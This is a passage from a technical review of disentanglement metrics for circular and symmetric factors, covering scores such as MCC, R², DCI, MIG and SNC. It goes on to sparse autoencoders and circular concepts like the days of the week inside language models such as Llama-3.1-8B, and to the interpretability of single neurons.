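Their remedy is to use several weighted orientations. Each dot contributes the orientation that would put it on the axis, with a weight that falls to zero as the dot approaches the centre. The result then changes smoothly from one orientation to the other. *LexiCan* (2026) instead assigns one exact representative to every set of points, including symmetric ones, and notes that exact constructions such as lexicographic sorting are not continuous.

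Dym and colleagues measured the effect of discontinuity only for a related problem, putting the points of a digit in a standard order. A classifier reached 85.6% accuracy with a discontinuous sorting rule and up to 88.7% with continuous weights, so the discontinuity reduced accuracy only modestly.

### What a poor subspace score means

Tonnaer and colleagues derive their metric, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$, on the assumption that exactly one rotation leads from any view to any other. They say this holds in most practical cases with a suitable description of the group. The evaluator could treat a quarter turn as a full cycle if the data contained only a square box, but no single description works for a box and a mug together.

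Suppose the metric is set up for a code that goes round its circle once per turn, but an object looks the same after half a turn. Opposite views have the same code, but the metric rotates them back by angles that differ by 180 degrees, so they cancel. For any encoder that responds to the object's orientation, the mean is then zero and the spread is 1, the worst possible value. The codes also cancel for symmetries of any higher order. If 20 of 100 objects have such a symmetry, even the best encoder of this kind has an average spread of 0.2.

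*Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) provides a test with EquIN, a model that outputs a set of rotations for each picture instead of one, along with a separate code for identity. For a square box, the set should contain four rotations a quarter turn apart. The paper adapts the metric to compare sets.

One dataset used to test EquIN shows patterns of one to five arrows arranged evenly around a centre, so a pattern of four arrows looks the same after a quarter turn. A baseline that outputs a single rotation scored 1.582, and EquIN with five rotations scored 0.009. Two unrelated points on a unit circle have an average squared distance of 2, so the baseline would score 1.6 if it was perfect on the single arrow and no better than chance on the other four patterns.

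For the five ModelNet objects, of which the lamp, the stool and the chair look the same after a quarter turn, the same calculation predicts a score of 1.2, fairly close to the baseline's 1.003 ± 0.228. EquIN scored 0.003 with ten rotations. Almost all of the baseline's poor score could therefore come from allowing only one orientation per picture.

EquIN outputs a fixed number of rotations, which must be at least the number of symmetries the object has. It therefore doesn't handle a ball or a cylinder, which infinitely many rotations leave unchanged. The correct set also still changes abruptly from three rotations to one when a faint mark appears on the triangle. The weights of Dym and colleagues would avoid this abrupt change.

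On turntable data, the published version of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ lets the evaluator choose a different frequency for each object. This removes the penalty for the box, but the metric no longer compares one object with another. The box's symmetry doesn't affect the angle score of Pfau and colleagues, because that score uses only very small turns. With a ball, it would have no direction to measure, since no turn changes the picture.

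Symmetric objects lower the maximum possible score, even for explicitness. Labels for 64 orientations contain 6 bits, but the box's 16 distinct views provide at most 4 bits, and the ball provides none. An evaluator can correct this by giving the same label to orientations that look the same, separately for each object. If the objects are few and distinct, a score that is still poor after this correction is due to the model or to the metric's other assumptions.

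## Artificial encoders that test the scores against known answers

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) extend the test with a hand-made code for a rotating object to many kinds of code. They sample factors at random and compute the codes from them by formula, so any wrong score is due to the metric. Most of their tests use five factors and 1,000 samples.

Identifiability is the study of when a method is guaranteed to recover the true factors, and its usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In a review of 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. *CausalVerse* (2025) and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) both use MCC for single coordinates and R² for groups of coordinates.

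### What counts as a perfect recovery

To compute MCC, the evaluator correlates every factor $z_i$ with every coordinate $\hat z_j$ and pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the total correlation is as large as possible. For $d$ factors,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over the possible pairings.

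Joshi and colleagues match each score to the changes it should ignore. MCC should stay at 1 if the encoder reorders the factors or rescales them. A version based on ranks also allows each factor to be stretched unevenly, as long as its values stay in the same order. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains. If the regression is linear, R² allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it gives a disentangled code and a rotated one the same score. DCI disentanglement requires each coordinate to be important for at most one factor, but allows several coordinates to encode the same factor.

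The tests independently vary how the factors depend on each other and how the code is arranged. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the dependencies between factors with an electrical circuit. Temperature and current can vary independently, or a thermostat can correlate them. Temperature alone determines resistance, while current and resistance together determine voltage. The code can have fewer coordinates than factors, the same number, or more, and each coordinate can hold one factor, a mixture of factors, or only part of one.

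### The distributed encoder

In a distributed code, several coordinates jointly determine a factor that none of them determines alone. The example in the paper is a voltage $V$ that depends on two coordinates:

$$V = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}.$$

$V$ is the distance of the point $(a_1, a_2)$ from the origin, and the point's direction is free to vary. When an orientation is stored as a cosine and a sine, the direction encodes the factor instead, and the distance is always 1.

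MCC treats the two cases differently. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent standard normal variables. By symmetry, neither is correlated with $V$, so $V$ contributes 0 to MCC. An orientation contributes between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on which angle the evaluator sets as zero. MIG is 0 for both cases because the two coordinates are equally informative. DCI disentanglement can be 1 for both if the predictor is flexible enough.

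The FactorVAE score works better for the circle than for the distance $V$. Fixing the orientation fixes both coordinates, but fixing $V$ still lets the point move around a circle of radius $V$, so each coordinate has a variance of $V^2/2$. In 37% of batches, this is more than the coordinate's usual variance of 1, and the least variable coordinate is then likely to be one unrelated to $V$.

If the evaluator also counts the direction as a factor, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each encode two factors, so the pair is entangled. No rotation of the plane would separate the factors.

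Joshi and colleagues don't score this example, and it doesn't meet the formal definition in their appendix. That definition requires each coordinate to be a function of its own factor alone, but $a_1$ can change while $V$ stays the same. The codes they do score are much more relevant to orientation and identity. With two coordinates per factor, they use $\sin z$ and $\cos z$. With more, they divide the factor's range into intervals and give each interval a coordinate that is active only when the factor falls in that interval.

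MCC is about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and falls to about 0.65 with ten, although the code still determines every factor. DCI disentanglement stays near 1 throughout. MIG declines much as MCC does, while T-MEX, a score based on tests of conditional independence, declines less.

The 0.85 probably understates the penalty for a real orientation. Over a full turn, the sine's correlation with the raw angle is at most 0.78. If $z$ is instead a standard normal variable, as in the paper's tests of correlated factors, the correlation is 0.92, because 88% of the values lie within a quarter turn of zero, where the sine increases. The reported figure lies between the two. According to the caption of another figure, MCC is near 1 for the same kind of code with 20 factors. Rank correlation doesn't solve the problem, since it is 0.75 over a full turn.

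The interval code resembles a one-hot code, except that its factor has a natural order. If the factor is spread evenly over $k$ intervals and each coordinate is either on or off, the highest correlation between any coordinate and the factor is $\sqrt{3(k-1)}/k$. This is 0.52 for ten intervals and 0.17 for a one-hot code of 100 objects, measured against their arbitrary serial numbers. Joshi and colleagues list discrete factors among the cases their analysis doesn't cover.

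An evaluator could replace the serial number with 100 yes-or-no labels and the raw angle with its cosine and sine. The perfect code would then have an MCC of 1. But if the encoder's zero angle differed from the evaluator's by 45 degrees, the correlations for the angle would drop to 0.71. Linear R² would stay at 1, so it is the better choice for a factor that occupies a plane.

### Correlated factors, lost factors and small samples

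MCC can also be too high. Suppose two factors have correlation $\rho$, and each coordinate adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other factor to its own, so that $\hat z_1 = z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2 + \varepsilon z_1$. The correlation of each factor with its coordinate is

$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this gives 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for $\rho = 0.9$, although the mixing is the same. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes of highly correlated factors. DCI disentanglement has the opposite problem and falls almost to zero even for moderate linear mixing.

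MCC also fails to detect lost factors. When the code keeps only one of ten independent factors, MCC is still 1 because it averages only over matched pairs, whereas R² correctly falls to about 0.1.

The paper's results for DCI disentanglement conflict. According to a summary figure and a proof, the score is perfect even with nine of ten factors lost, because a factor that no coordinate can predict has no importance and drops out of the weighted average. But in the experiment on lost factors, the score declines steadily. The choice of predictor could explain the difference. A lasso can give a lost factor zero weight on every coordinate, as the proof assumes. Decision-tree software often rescales the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even one the trees can't predict. The single remaining coordinate would then seem equally important for all ten factors, and the score would be 0.

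An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. If one factor is the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stay near 1 when the encoder omits the cube. If two factors jointly determine a third, as current and resistance determine voltage, both scores wrongly fall when the encoder omits the third. MCC stays at 1 in both cases, but only because it does not penalize any omission, even one that loses information.

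Joshi and colleagues also score random numbers unrelated to the factors. MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of coordinates $m$ exceeds a tenth of the number of samples $n$.

That rule is too simple because their own estimate of the score for random codes, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, depends much more on the number of samples than on the ratio. Their printed values fit a code of ten coordinates, for which a ratio of one half means only 20 samples. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, the ratio is the same but the estimate is below 0.05. With the same number of coordinates but only 400 samples, it is 0.20. For the 102-coordinate code and its 6,400 pictures, it is 0.04. Their advice to score a random code of the same size and report the result alongside the model's is more useful.

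Lengthening a code can also raise its DCI disentanglement score. For a linear mixture of all the factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Codes for identity tend to be long. With the circle included, the one-hot code for 100 objects has 51 coordinates per factor. A high DCI score for a trained code of that length is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement, unless a deliberately mixed code of the same length scores much lower.

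R² does best overall. It is close to 0 for random codes and barely changes when the factors are correlated. The paper's summary figure also lists it as robust to extra coordinates, but the table of properties marks it as failing that test. R² also drops sharply on a code that transforms each factor nonlinearly and adds nonlinear mixtures. The paper describes the regression as linear in some places and nonlinear in another. This matters for orientation because a linear regression explains only 61% of the variance of the raw angle, while a flexible one can recover the angle almost completely. Even with a flexible regression, R² measures explicitness, so a thoroughly entangled code can score 1.

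### Scores that contradict their own definitions

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, asked whether each score is high for every code with the property the score is meant to measure, and low for every code without it. They tested BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement against modularity, and SAP and MIG against compactness. Of these five scores, only MIG met both conditions.

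Their counterexamples are small enough to check by hand:

- **BetaVAE:** Each of three coordinates copies one of two factors at random. The score is 0.997, although no coordinate belongs to one factor.
- **FactorVAE:** Each of three coordinates is a weighted sum of all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is 1.
- **DCI disentanglement:** Each of 11 coordinates has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. The score is only 0.6, because the entropy formula penalises many small leaks heavily.
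- **SAP:** Each coordinate is the 15th power of one factor. The score is 0.32, because a straight line fits that curve badly.

The paper also gives a code that SAP scores too high. Two coordinates copy the two factors, and the third is the sum of their 25th powers. The paper reports a score of 0.98, though the exact calculation gives 0.90. Both scores largely fail to penalize the third coordinate for mixing the factors.

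MIG passes because the test assumes compactness, meaning that a single latent should encode each factor. The test therefore counts a MIG of 0 for a cosine–sine pair or a one-hot block as correct, so passing it doesn't show that MIG suits a circular factor.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose a replacement, 3CharM. For each coordinate, the evaluator computes the difference between its mutual information with the best factor and with the second-best. Each factor's score is the largest difference among the coordinates for which it is the best factor, and the evaluator divides the sum of these scores by the factors' total entropy. Extra coordinates for the same factor don't lower the score, so a cosine–sine pair no longer scores 0. But a factor gets full credit only if a single coordinate supplies all the information about it. The perfect code for 100 rotating objects gets 5.03 of 6 bits for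 orientation and 0.08 of 6.64 for identity, so its 3CharM score is 0.40.

### Matching each factor to its own coordinate

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) criticises most scores for choosing the best coordinate for each factor separately, which can match two factors to the same coordinate. In its example, one coordinate predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy and the other is noise. If the second coordinate instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is better, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

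They therefore match all factors at once to different coordinates, as MCC does, but use mutual information instead of correlation. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy, adjusted for chance, of predicting the factor's value from the matched coordinate alone. In the example, it rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Neuron knockout (NK) is the accuracy a small neural network loses when it predicts the factor without the matched coordinate.

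NK can detect information that pairwise scores miss. Suppose a factor is 1 when two binary coordinates differ and 0 when they agree. Neither coordinate is informative alone, but together they determine the factor. Mahon and colleagues call this a distributed entanglement and want a metric to penalise it. Joshi and colleagues treat a factor that is spread over its own group of coordinates as fully recovered. They disagree about whether disentanglement should include compactness.

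For circular and one-hot codes, these scores make the assumption of one coordinate per factor stricter. A cosine narrows the orientation to two candidates, so SNC is at most 0.51. Removing the cosine leaves the sine, which is just as informative, so NK is about 0.49. A single one-hot coordinate has an SNC of 0.01. Its NK is exactly 0 because the other 99 coordinates still identify the object. If they are all zero, the object must be the one whose coordinate was removed.

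Mahon and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that researchers might otherwise have to search exponentially many groups of coordinates to find a factor. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) offers a way to automate the search. One version uses classifiers' feature importances. Another swaps groups of coordinates between samples, decodes the results and uses a pretrained classifier to identify which factor changed.

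To evaluate SNC, Mahon and colleagues tested whether classifiers recognise combinations of shape and size that were missing from training. Across six models and three datasets, SNC correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on this task, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.46 for DCI disentanglement. A supervised model that gives each factor a group of coordinates almost never got both shape and size right. But the models did little better than chance on two of the datasets, and a single coordinate can represent size or a choice among a few shapes without much difficulty.

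Their detailed results do include orientation on dSprites. For the β-VAE, the matched coordinate identified orientation with 7% accuracy, a linear classifier on all coordinates with 8%, and a neural network with 65%. A clean cosine–sine pair can't explain this, because a linear classifier could identify every orientation from it. Some of the gap may come from the shapes, since a square and an ellipse look almost the same at several orientations, so their orientations can't be encoded on the same circle as those of a less symmetric shape.

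### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, start from the problem that correlated factors inevitably share information. If most banana-shaped fruits are yellow, even a coordinate that records only shape is informative about colour. They define two scores for a coordinate $Z_j$ and a factor $Y_i$:

$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(Z_j; Y_i)}{H(Z_j)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(Z_j; Y_i)}{H(Y_i)}.$$

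Minimality is the share of the coordinate's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the coordinate supplies. The evaluator averages minimality over coordinates, using the best factor for each, and sufficiency over factors, using the best coordinate for each.

Minimality correctly gives the perfect code a score of 1 for both the circle and the one-hot block, because every coordinate depends on only one factor. In the voltage example, it would also detect that $a_1$ varies with a direction that isn't on the list of factors, which DCI disentanglement can miss. Sufficiency has the familiar problem of relying on a single coordinate per factor.

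The table compares these proposals with MCC and linear R². Its scores apply when the values are exact, the labels are a raw angle and a serial number, and the cut angle starts at the evaluator's zero. The table lists 3CharM separately for each factor.

| Score | Cosine and sine | One-hot code, 100 objects | Cut angle or serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Linear R² | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
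| 3CharM | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1 |
| SNC | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 |
| NK | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1 |

Almudévar and Ortega's artificial codes also use cosines, but only over half a turn, where each cosine value corresponds to one factor value, so these tests never include a full circle. When factors were correlated, sufficiency predicted classifier accuracy better than the other scores did, across 36 trained encoders per dataset. But the classifiers were given only one coordinate at a time, so the test relied on the same assumption as the score.

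Almudévar and Ortega's definitions also allow $Z_j$ to be a group of coordinates. If the cosine and sine form one group and the one-hot block another, minimality and sufficiency are both 1 for the perfect code. But the information is harder to estimate for larger groups. With 20 bins per coordinate, the two coordinates of a circle give 400 cells, while a five-coordinate embedding of identity gives 3.2 million. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that binning doesn't scale to groups of this size and suggest estimators that don't need bins, such as one based on distances between neighbouring points.

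## Circular concepts in language models and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the layers pass along a vector of numbers called the activation, and each layer adds to this vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers.

Researchers who study activations often assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each concept has its own direction, at any angle to the axes, and that the model adds more of that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The hypothesis doesn't require factors to line up with coordinates, so it can describe a rotated code. But it allows only one dimension per concept, so circular concepts fit it no better than they fit MIG.

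In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every concept lies along a line and the claim that an activation is a sum of a few concepts out of a very large number. They dispute only the first, and their counterexample is the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle.

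### Concepts that do not split into lines

Any plane has two axes, so a sceptic could describe a circle as two one-dimensional concepts that happen to occur together. Engels and colleagues therefore define when such a split is legitimate. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places are their example.
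- The feature is a mixture of cases that do not overlap, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is a one-hot code for breeds of dog, where only one breed is present at a time.

Under this definition, a one-hot code for the identity of 100 objects reduces to 100 separate on-off features, each with its own direction, so it is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. A circular code for orientation is irreducible because knowing the cosine always narrows down the sine, and each is zero only at isolated angles.

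Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with two numbers. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ that any rotation can achieve, and it is 0 for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points $f$ that fit into a narrow band around a line (or, in more dimensions, around a flat surface):

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right),$$

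with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their tests. For the one-hot code of 100 objects the index is at least 0.99, because any single coordinate is 0 for 99 of them.

If seven equally common days are spaced evenly around a circle, no such band contains more than two of them, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 0.29. The separability index is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to name a day. The seven points are therefore clearly irreducible by both measures, even with nothing between them. The tests can show that a concept needs a plane, but not that it varies continuously.

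To find such planes without knowing where to look, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives each dictionary entry $D_i$ an activity $z_i$, which cannot be negative, and its decoder adds up the entries in proportion:

$$\hat x = \sum_i z_i D_i.$$

Training minimises the squared error of $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the activities that makes most of them zero for any given token. The list of activities is a code, like a VAE's, with one coordinate for each dictionary entry. Users usually hope to find one concept per entry.

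Engels and colleagues reasoned that an SAE would cover an irreducible plane with many dictionary entries pointing in similar directions. They grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results. They found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B then showed that the models use these circles to answer modular arithmetic questions, such as which day comes a certain number of days after another.

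### A circle covered with 4, 8 or 24 directions

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, isolated this behaviour by training small SAEs only on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 entries, the SAE's directions spread around the circle, and each entry became active on one arc. The total loss fell slightly as the number of entries grew, and levelled off only after dozens had been added.

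A short calculation explains the slight fall. Their penalty is the sum of the activities. Suppose the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced directions and rebuilds each point exactly from the two directions on either side of it. The average sum of the activities is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

With four directions, a point halfway between two of them needs a large amount of both, while with 24, every point is close to some direction. A real encoder can only approximate these activities, because each one is a linear function of the input before the cut-off at zero. The table also gives two scores for a dictionary of 512 entries, assuming that the entries on the circle are equally important and the rest do not respond to it.

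| Directions on the circle | Arc on which each is active | Average sum of activities | Cosine between neighbours | MIG | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.49 |

All three codes are perfectly modular, since every entry responds only to the circle. The training penalty pushes the SAE towards codes lower in the table, which are progressively less compact. So for a circular factor, SAE training favors codes that the completeness score rates lower, although both reward a kind of simplicity.

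Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE could use its entries on common manifolds instead of learning rare concepts. In their model, the frequency of concepts falls as a power of their rank with exponent $1+\alpha$, and the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of entries assigned to it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, manifolds take up most of the entries. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was such a manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million concepts.

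Circles probably don't pose this danger. By the formula above, the part of the penalty that extra entries can still remove shrinks quickly, as $1/n^2$. With the frequencies from the simulation ($\alpha = 0.5$) and a penalty weight of 0.1, an SAE that has learned a million concepts would use about 900 entries for its most common circle, less than 0.1% of its entries. Spheres in six to eight dimensions are more worrying because Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 for them.

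Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling stops early if the points vary in their distance from the centre. When this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A circle thickened into such a ring would get four entries, however large the dictionary. They consider varying distances more realistic, because concepts in real models vary in strength, and call this probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

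Checks on trained SAEs did not settle whether dozens of entries tile a single circle. If dozens did, each would have a near-identical neighbour. In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, few entries had one, and in one SAE examined more closely, these neighbours were dead, meaning they never became active. In an image model, many entries had close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

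### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) put the question in a form that an evaluator can score in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a ray. They then distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold that occupies $k$ dimensions.

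**Subspace capture** means that one fixed group of at most $k$ entries reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a small error, with only the entries' activations changing from point to point. For a circle, $k$ is 2, and the two activations ideally resemble a cosine and a sine.

**Tiling** means entries specialise in different regions of the manifold, as in Michaud and colleagues' circle. Bhalla and colleagues divide it into two forms. In *shattering*, distant regions use almost entirely different entries. In *dilution*, the sets of active entries overlap heavily, but no group of only $k$ entries is enough for the whole manifold.

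The definition of capture has a difficulty with circles because activities can't be negative. Two entries can therefore reach only the points in the wedge between their directions, which is always narrower than half a turn. A circle centred on the origin needs at least three entries, or four if each end of each axis has its own entry. Two entries can capture a circle only if its centre is far enough from the origin for the whole circle to fit inside the wedge.

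To compute restricted R², the score that goes with the definition, the evaluator keeps only the entries that explain the most variance in a manifold and measures the share of the variance they reproduce. A cosine–sine pair with signed values would score 1 with two entries. Any two of the four one-ended entries reproduce exactly half the variance if the evaluator adds up their contributions, and all four reproduce everything. Bhalla and colleagues vary the number of selected entries around $k$, which can distinguish this harmless doubling from two entries to four from real fragmentation.

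Restricted R² still measures compactness, but its target is the dimension of the manifold rather than one coordinate. It also suits object identity. A one-hot code for 100 objects spans about 100 dimensions, so the score allows about 100 entries. Using different entries for different objects is not a defect, because the objects have no geometry between them to break up. On a continuous circle, using different entries for different arcs hides the connection between neighbouring arcs.

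Bhalla and colleagues tested the score on artificial data with eight kinds of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. The data had six variants of each kind, 48 manifolds in total, placed at random angles in 128 dimensions. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active dictionary entries for each input. The SAEs had 512 entries, about 11 per manifold.

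Restricted R² was highest when about four entries were active. With fewer, the SAE shared entries between unrelated manifolds and shattered each manifold, whereas with more, several redundant entries responded to every point, diluting the manifolds. The best number presumably depends on how many manifolds each input contains and how many dimensions they have, so this benchmark's result does not imply that four is best for language models.

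### Grouping entries by when they are active

If an SAE spreads a circle over many entries, a user has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping entries that point in similar directions. On the toy circle, linking every pair with a cosine above 0.9 would join the set of 24 entries into one chain but leave the sets of 8 and 4 unconnected. The method works worst when the SAE captures a plane most neatly, because the entries can then be perpendicular.

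Bhalla and colleagues look at activity instead of direction. They record for each input whether entry $i$ is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the association between entries $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive for entries that tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative for entries that exclude each other, as in shattering. Dilution produces both signs. A strong coupling of either sign is evidence that two entries belong to the same manifold. On the artificial data, the groups found this way matched the true manifolds, and decoding each group separately recovered the shape of its manifold, even outside the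 range where the SAE captured the manifolds.

Negative couplings must be hard to estimate for rare concepts. If two unrelated entries are each active on one token in 10,000, they coincide on average only once in 100 million tokens, so an evaluator needs far more text than that to distinguish a pair that never coincides from an unrelated pair.

### Dictionaries trained on Llama

The same group then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many entries as the activations have dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 entries active at a time. For each concept they studied, the researchers used prompts that varied mainly in that concept. The concepts included days of the week (a circle), years (a helix), colours (a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle) and temperature (a line).

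None of the designs achieved compact capture. Restricted R² kept rising as entries were added and levelled off only when their number was well above the manifold's dimension, so the paper places current SAEs in the dilution regime. The published curve averages over manifolds and designs, so it gives no separate figure for the weekday circle. Some of the excess entries are also unavoidable because activities can't be negative.

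Individual entries behaved like detectors for part of a manifold. For years, many entries responded to the last digit, and so to one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. On the weekday circle, different entries responded to different days. This makes single entries poor tools for steering the model. Increasing the activity of a "Wednesday" entry pushes the activation outwards from the circle, but reaching Thursday requires moving around it.

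Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their dictionary directions matched only weakly, but their activities on points from one manifold gave closely matching coordinate systems. A score that compares SAEs entry by entry would show low similarity here, even though the SAEs capture the manifold's shape in much the same way.

A comparison of ways to group real entries used the three best entries for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts cleanly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is. Directions and ordinary correlations did not separate them. The test used only nine entries, and the simpler measure's success suggests that the full Ising model may not always be necessary.

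Applied without labels to one SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues note that entries responding to several concepts blur the signal, and that the groups can only be as good as the underlying tiling. They describe such after-the-fact grouping as a workaround, and say that calling these shapes manifolds is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since real activations may not form smooth surfaces.

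### Seven days with nothing in between

That hope now looks doubtful for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early hour moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Bhalla and colleagues likewise moved activations from one day to the next and saw the model's predictions change smoothly.

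Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and moved around it in equal steps. When they intervened at layer 2, later layers and the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement produced a smoother change. Smooth predictions after a late intervention are therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

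The researchers also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier work had found that such changes have the least effect around activations that occur naturally. The effect had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Part of this pattern came from the model's tendency to output the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words.

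To look for something that might fill the gaps between days, Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shift that Engels and colleagues had seen was real but small, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering around the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour, while steering outside the circle moved it by one to two hours.

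Neither uncertainty between two days nor ordinary text filled the gaps between the spokes. Uncertainty mostly changed how far along a spoke the activation lay. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations clustered on the seven spokes, and the surrounding words shifted all seven together without rotating the circle.

If the model has seven states for weekdays, a dictionary with one entry per day describes it well and should score well. Restricted R² with two entries would instead give that dictionary a lower score for splitting up a circle, and its MIG would be 0 because all seven entries are equally informative. The circular arrangement still matters, since a rotation of 51.4 degrees takes each day to the next, just as a rotation moves the disc one column along in Flatland. Arithmetic with days needs only those seven positions. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, so hue,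 temperature and the other concepts may well be continuous.

### What single neurons can hold

In a different line of work from late 2026, researchers question whether they need learned dictionaries at all. A language model has layers of units called neurons between the parts that move information from token to token, and each neuron's activity is a single number. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

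In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata argued that this impression came mostly from poor tools and flaws in early models. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He stresses that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

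A neuron's apparently unrelated functions often have a common history. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

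Two other studies support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits around neurons in another Qwen model. They found that most neurons have one function, or one that far outweighs the rest, though some have several meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the activation. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

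These findings support modularity, the property that each coordinate serves at most one factor. They are evidence against the view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, which was a main reason for training SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using SAE entries, which weakens another reason for training SAEs.

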